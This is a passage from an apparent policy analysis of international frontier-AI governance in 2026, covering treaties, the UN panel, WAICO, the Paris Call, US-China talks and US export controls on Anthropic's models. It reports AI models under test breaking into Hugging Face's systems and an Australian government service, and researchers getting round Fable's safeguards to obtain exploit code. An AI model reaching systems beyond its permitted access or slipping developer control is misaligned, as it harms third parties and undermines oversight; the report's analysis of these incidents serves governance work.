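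Three exemptions narrow the treaty further. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally leaves out research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption may matter most for frontier AI, because Paul Christiano's main fear is that people could lose control of a system while it is still inside its developer's data centre.

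Nick Reiners, an analyst quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, argues that the convention is not especially binding because it gives states a choice over private companies. He adds that the security exemption would leave Israel, which has signed, free to use AI to select targets in Gaza. The convention could still help people harmed by a public authority's biased or faulty system, but that is a different problem from controlling the most capable models.

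No one has had to comply with the Council of Europe's AI convention yet. It binds no one until five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members (Covington, *International CoE Convention on AI*, 2024). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), which counted 21 signatories when Albania signed a month later. In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

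The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU isn't a member. EU countries have not been signing separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Iceland and Britain. A fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027, about five years after negotiations began. The United States signed in September 2024 but won't be bound unless it ratifies.

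### Shared science at the UN

UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 and restricted them to non-military AI. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve three-year terms. Its chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year. It has no power to inspect companies or demand their data.

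Tanner and colleagues summarise the panel's first report, published in July 2026. The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harm and chatbots that flatter their users.

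The chairs made no policy recommendations, because they feared that doing so would politicise the evidence. That may help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation, but it also leaves each government to decide whether the evidence justifies acting.

The panel's yearly schedule is a more serious limit. Its next full report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. If METR's fastest estimate holds, AI time horizons will be about seven times longer by then. The panel plans to publish shorter papers in between, but these will cover the environment, children's safety and how well existing governance works, not frontier capabilities.

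The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments did not negotiate binding rules there.

In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no frontier developers and few AI specialists may reasonably worry more about being left out than about a loss of control over AI built elsewhere. The American representative, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and growth, while the EU representative called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

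Tanner and colleagues describe a private discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the dialogue may end before the panel does.

Chatham House complains more broadly that UN decisions by consensus tend towards whatever the least willing country will accept. It adds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. These would be serious objections to a UN body that had to license models or order a pause, but they matter less for a panel that publishes evidence, because others can use its findings even if governments don't agree with them.

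### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that will promote cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan signed, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Russia, Brazil and Cuba.

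More countries joined later in July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026). Xinhua's 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. They quote a Chinese spokesman as saying the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

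China got this far quickly partly because joining requires so little of members. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, points out that the agreement also needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum on its Council, which can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting if it can't reach consensus. With three members, two could take decisions for the whole organisation. If all 38 ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could pass a decision.

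Majority voting could let WAICO act faster than the UN. But so far its announced plans involve spreading AI, and China has not offered to let it inspect Chinese developers. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that no Western country had joined, and thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

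Still, an organisation with a treaty, a council and a secretariat could take on more responsibilities later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did with inspections. But WAICO lacks the American participation that the IAEA had from the start.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

In summer 2026, warnings from inside the AI industry gave politicians a new reason to act. On 29 July, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them (described in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). In September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, issued another public warning.

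The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded by telling reporters that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. By 16 September he was in close contact with other leaders about AI, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Five days later, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

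In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission say they want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators to get enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

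The leaders demanded "mandatory" testing from companies but did not commit to passing laws that would require it. Testing before deployment can also come too late. Tanner and colleagues mention a breach of internal data at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that happened while OpenAI was testing models it had not yet released.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call. Few heads of government had previously asked for an international body tied to capability thresholds, and Shlomit Wagman proposes a similar one for the United States and China. But the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" the idea. They did not define a threshold, and even if the body convened states when a model crossed one, those states would still have to agree on what to do.

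The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China have not signed. According to the UN panel, these two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a rule that applied only to the signatories would not cover most frontier development. The Netherlands has some leverage over both countries through ASML's chip-making machines, but the Call does not commit the Dutch government to use it.

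The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. The clearest follow-up came on 9 November, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, many by video, and some signed a new declaration known as the Paris Call.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork. Unlike the Call, it has company signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch list has nine countries, among them France, Britain and Japan. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries but more companies, ten in all. Neither list includes the United States or China, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and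 Meta also didn't sign.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and to set up ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company argue that its current practice is enough. OpenAI had shut down a training service after an incident in July, before it signed, so at least one signatory could already do part of what it had promised.

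Governments and companies also agreed to work on a common method for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share timely information about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A fair test of its value would be whether signatory companies let evaluators see more in 2027 than in 2026, and whether Google and Meta fall behind them.

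Some of the governments are continuing in smaller groups. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

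### The deadline for red lines

In September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

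As of early December 2026, governments have no such agreement and, with less than a month left, will almost certainly miss the deadline. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that the campaigners wanted red lines that would build on and enforce existing frameworks and company promises. Existing arrangements cover parts of this. The companies that signed in Seoul set their own limits. The Council of Europe convention will be binding but sets no limit on AI capabilities. The Call for Control refers to thresholds without naming any, and the Paris Call has no enforcement.

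The deadline allowed only 15 months. Governments have occasionally gone from proposal to signature that quickly, as they did with the Washington Naval Treaty and the convention on nuclear accident warnings, but many agreements on dangerous technologies took years longer. Within a year of the appeal, the leaders of 20 countries were asking for an institution to monitor thresholds, but they asked other governments only to begin exploring what the campaign wanted finished by the deadline.

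### Whether science and norms have to come first

Defenders of the slower approach reply that governments can't agree on limits before they agree on the facts. Chatham House, though pessimistic about most existing institutions, accepts that international agreements need a shared basic assessment of risk. A government that learns about a danger only from a rival, or from companies with products to sell, has good reason to be suspicious. The ozone negotiators agreed on research before cuts.

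Voluntary norms can also prepare the way for laws. A legislature can build on companies' existing safety frameworks by requiring every large developer to publish one, as California has done. This supports the case for the Seoul commitments, though national and state governments supplied the legal force and might have acted without a summit.

Shared scientific reports seem to be helping specialists agree on which AI risks matter. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw growing agreement across international meetings, partly because Bengio's safety report and the UN panel's report cover similar risks. Both reports also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

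But the panel itself warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, which weakens the case for waiting. Even with better evidence, governments may still be too uncertain to act, as the players were in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. And governments that rank capacity building above safety may accept the panel's findings without changing their priorities.

The defenders are therefore more persuasive about limits on development than about other tasks. Two governments that disagree about whether AI could escape human control can still agree on how to report an AI incident or run a test, without waiting for the panel's third report.

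### Starting with the willing

If agreement among all 193 UN members takes too long, some states could start without the rest. Macron proposed something like this at Évian, where he said several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards, including in cybersecurity (Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*). The Paris Call, which also includes companies, can be seen as an early version of this approach.

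A group of willing countries should be able to agree on common standards fairly easily, because each member gains when the others use the same methods. They could also exchange warnings and let evaluators in one country rely on tests done in another. If enough of them bought AI only from developers that met the standards, companies outside the group would have a commercial reason to meet them too. This would work best if the group included large markets, such as the EU and Japan, and its members were willing to do without models that fell short of the standards.

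The second condition is hard to meet. Chatham House argues that fear of losing access to frontier technology has made middle powers less willing to pursue strict rules. Many still signed the later Call for Control, but signing an appeal requires no sacrifice. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A government in that position may hesitate to exclude an American company over a missed safety test.

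Uppsala University (2026) describes a proposal to reduce this dependence. Middle-sized economies would pool their computing power, energy, data and skilled people to build competitive frontier models. The partners would gain bargaining power and a supplier that no foreign government could cut off. They would also add a competitor at the frontier, which makes the race more dangerous in most versions of the models by Armstrong and colleagues. The effect would depend on whether the partnership followed strict safety rules even when it fell behind.

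Countries can join more than one camp. Kazakhstan has joined WAICO and Pax Silica, and its president signed the Call for Control. Governments with ties to several groups could help share test methods or incident formats between groups that rarely talk to each other, provided the methods don't require anyone to reveal secrets.

But a coalition can't slow the leading developers by itself. If the nine countries in the Paris Call stopped all frontier training, the largest American and Chinese projects would continue. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so British diplomats would have to offer a standard that the two could accept without first trusting each other.

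## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are missing from both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. They have most of the computing power for AI, and their companies build nearly all frontier models. If both governments adopted a rule and enforced it at home, it would bind almost everyone now able to break it.

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. By early December, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

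### How far apart they are

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. If METR's fastest trend holds, time horizons grow almost fourfold in seven months, so a short lag can still mean a large difference in what models can do.

The true gap could be wider or narrower than public comparisons suggest, because companies test models for some time before releasing them and outsiders can't compare unreleased models. Theft could also close the gap quickly. Shortly before President Trump went to Beijing in May, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

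China is further behind in chips than in AI models. The United States lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, but they have ordered few. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own chips, in which he says it is "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in presenting the export controls as a success. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, because its developers can learn from published research and rent foreign computing power.

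A gap of about seven months complicates diplomacy. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, a trailing competitor may gamble if it is hostile and close enough to win, and nobody knows whether seven months is close enough.

### From Beijing to Washington

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

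Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. They also discussed guardrails for AI, but Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) points out that they signed nothing.

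On the weekend before Xi's visit in September, trade negotiators resumed talks on trade and AI where Bessent said they had "left off in Beijing" (Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

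The trade channel already existed. Senior officials on both sides knew each other and met often, so they didn't have to spend months arguing about who should attend. But people who negotiate tariffs aren't experts in testing AI models, and a quarrel over trade could interrupt the talks on AI.

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two sides should keep talking about it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials discussing the same measures that Trump was rejecting in public.

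The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the term doesn't limit the dialogue to systems far beyond human ability.

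China confirmed both results the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But they reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit.

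### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the third meeting in a speech on 10 November. The United States expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

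Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. It also reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese text adds that Trump named super intelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither version mentions military AI or the incident channel.

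The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use the technology and, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target during a battle, but the second might only require a general to approve the battle. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

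Even the broad form wouldn't restrain frontier AI developers, because it concerns how armed forces use AI. A company could train a far more capable model without breaking it.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further than other accounts, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese accounts or in AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview, and it may only be a grander description of the understanding on military AI. Without a list of the guardrails, nobody can tell whether either country is following them.

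The table compares what each government has said since September.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Missing from the summary of the September results |
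| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Xi called for it in September and November |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Missing from the account of the Shenzhen meeting |

Only the first two rows show a result that both governments have announced, and even there they use different names. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials still call it AI. Bessent may still be right about military AI, because official summaries leave things out, but China's silence on the subject means that Beijing could later deny having made a commitment without contradicting its own account.

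Two other events that week limited expectations. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. At the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His stated objection, that regulation could hamper innovation, also applies to a deal with China alone, though he could reject global rules and still accept such a deal.

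It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Their accounts of Shenzhen don't mention a round, and neither government appears to have announced one since. Officials may have met in private, or they may count the summit as the round, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. The governments have not published a shared test method, a list of incidents or a date for another round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with tariffs.

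### The incident channel as a working mechanism

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but they have not published its rules. According to EconoTimes, nobody outside the governments knows who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The convention that followed Chernobyl answers comparable questions in its text. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

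In 2026, a model that OpenAI was evaluating and had not yet released got into Hugging Face's systems and reached internal data. Both companies are American, so whether the United States should have told China depends on which incidents the channel covers. If it covers only harm to the other country, the United States would have had nothing to report. If it covers any model that breaks into outside systems during a test, the United States should have reported the breach, even though no Chinese organisation was the target. Hugging Face also hosts the work of Chinese developers, so a slightly different breach might have affected them directly.

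A second incident did cross a border. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers. At first, they could not have known whether a company had lost control of a test or an intelligence agency had attacked. Players in RAND's exercise on a rogue AI faced the same uncertainty and couldn't agree on a response. A warning within hours could prevent a dangerous mistake.

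Several people would have to act before that warning arrived. The company would have to notice the intrusion and tell the American government, and an official would have to decide that it was serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing with the authority to act on the message would then have to take it and understand it. This last step failed in an earlier crisis, in February 2023, when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

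The recipient would also have to believe the message. A government that had launched a cyberattack could falsely claim that a test had gone wrong. An honest sender could prove its case by sharing records of the test, but these might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even those.

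Governments also have more reason to report some incidents than others. Suppose a government loses 2 units by admitting an incident, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and 20 if it stays silent and its rival finds out. Reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. The chance is probably higher than that for an intrusion into a Chinese ministry, because Chinese security staff might well find it. It is probably lower for a model that resisted its developers inside an American data centre, since Beijing would be unlikely to learn of it. The channel is therefore best suited to preventing one country from misreading an accident as an attack. It is much less useful for warning that a developer is losing control of its own system, which may be the more important danger.

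The missing rules don't require a treaty. Within weeks, officials could probably list example incidents, name an office on each side and practise with a mock alert. They may already have done some of this in private. If so, publishing the list would help, because companies need to know what the channel is for to report the right incidents to their governments.

### A first step, or talk while the race goes on

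Those who see progress can point out that the channel was announced about four months after the Beijing visit, while a broad treaty tends to take four years. Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI dialogue could matter more in the long run than the tariff truce. CBS News found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

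Frequent meetings may help in themselves, because four summits in one year would give both presidents some reason to expect to deal with each other again. Bessent also argues that the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition. This is plausible for warnings, because neither country gains from a war that starts by accident. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 while they continued to build missiles.

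The opposing view is that the talks have not constrained anyone. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). If he believes that, he has little reason to protect future cooperation. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for global competition. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

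Company leaders give the same reason for not slowing down more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development that month. Both companies made these decisions before the Washington summit. An agreement with Beijing could make such restraint easier to sustain by reducing the fear of being overtaken, but the dialogue has not yet given the companies that reassurance.

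The chip restrictions are weaker evidence for the pessimists than they first appear, because a government can deny its rival technology and still use a phone line to warn it of accidents. The restrictions matter more for an agreement to limit development, because if China expects Washington to keep tightening its access to chips, it may prefer to catch up before negotiating.

The first reading seems right about warnings and the second about limits. Washington and Beijing have shown that they can agree quickly on something that requires little of either and benefits both. They have not reached the harder questions of what each would give up and how the other would check, and verification needs preparation that neither has announced. In the ten weeks between the Washington summit and early December, neither government published any rules for using the channel, while time horizons grew by more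 than half if METR's fastest trend held.

### What a deal between two states leaves out

In the Australian case, a model from an American company entered another government's system, and Canberra would not have received a warning through a line between Washington and Beijing. Most countries could suffer from an accident involving an AI system they did not build. They depend on the developer's government to tell them, or on a wider arrangement such as the incident sharing promised in the Paris Call.

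Other countries host some of the computing power. The new American restrictions cover overseas data centres because Chinese companies can rent chips there, and a joint limit on training would face the same problem. American and Chinese inspectors could visit sites in their own countries, but they would need permission from every other government whose data centres were large enough to matter. If a third country refused, developers could move work there.

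Openly released models are a harder problem still, because one government can alert the other that a model is dangerous, but the alert can't stop people from using it. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, and Roytburg reports that Beijing is using open-source AI to court the rest of the world. China would therefore lose influence as well as business if it restricted such releases. American officials have an obvious reason to ask for these restrictions, but they would need to offer something in return.

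Of the items on Bessent's agenda, testing before release would help most here, because a developer can still withhold a model that fails. It would work only if the two governments agreed on which results are bad enough to keep a model's weights private. China has not yet publicly accepted that testing is on the agenda.

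## What national governments have done alone, and where their reach ends

The US government can keep an American model off the market without asking China or any other country. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in a single evening. No diplomatic process has moved nearly as fast, but the withdrawal also showed how much trouble one government can cause abroad by acting alone.

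### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the order gave federal agencies 60 days to work out how to measure models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could bring such models to the government before release. The order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence.

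Ten days later the government required a licence anyway, under a different law. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released that Tuesday. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was limited to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everybody.

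The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to the workings of a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws in the company's own tests, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get from a Chinese model.

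The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

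The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The department can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's users receive answers to their questions, not the model's weights. The department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

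The government could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The *Review* finds this unpersuasive because a determined engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government's controls prompted at least one lawsuit, filed on 23 June, but the government ended them a week later.

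The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable's users regained access the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, warn them quickly of serious misuse and set aside computing power for government testing.

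Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wide release had to wait until the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary framework is now voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has kept it secret. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its reading fairly well.

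Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review saved time, but it also left no published standard that a company could try to meet or another government could adopt. An international agreement on when to stop a release would need such a standard.

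### The view from outside

The order most clearly affected people who had no say in it. British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The EU's cybersecurity agency also lost access, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get it back (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). A European Commission spokesman accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

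When the EU joined Pax Silica later that month, it mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but it did not get even an informal one. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans misread the episode. In his view, the administration was reacting hastily to a security report with the only tool it had, and it has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. He still expects the fear to have consequences. European governments may build their own systems, or turn to Chinese open models that cost much less to run and that no foreign government can switch off.

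Both responses make frontier AI harder to govern. A competitive European developer would add another company to the race. If Europeans move to open Chinese models, they will be using systems that nobody can withdraw after a dangerous discovery. A safety measure that one state takes alone can therefore leave that state with less control over the next model, even if the measure was justified. The order might have done less damage if the allies had agreed beforehand on when to suspend a model and who would keep access for defence.

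### How long the laws took

The June order was quick because it relied on a law from 2018. New laws take longer, as the table shows.

| Rule | Counted from | Adopted | Enforceable from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release of the models, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Same day | 3 days |
| China's measures on generative AI | Public draft, April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
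| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Senate vote, May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | 7 months; 19 for the audits |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Commission proposal, April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

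The Illinois figure is too low because it leaves out the work before the Senate vote. Even so, each of the three American states needed less than half of the roughly four years that a broad treaty takes to enter into force. The EU took longer than that. Its law is the most like a treaty, since 27 governments and a parliament had to agree on it, and they added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. Yet governments drafted and adopted the convention on nuclear accident warnings in five months, about as fast as China wrote its measures. How many parties have to agree and how much they are asked to give up seem to matter more than whether the result is a law or a treaty.

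### What the laws require

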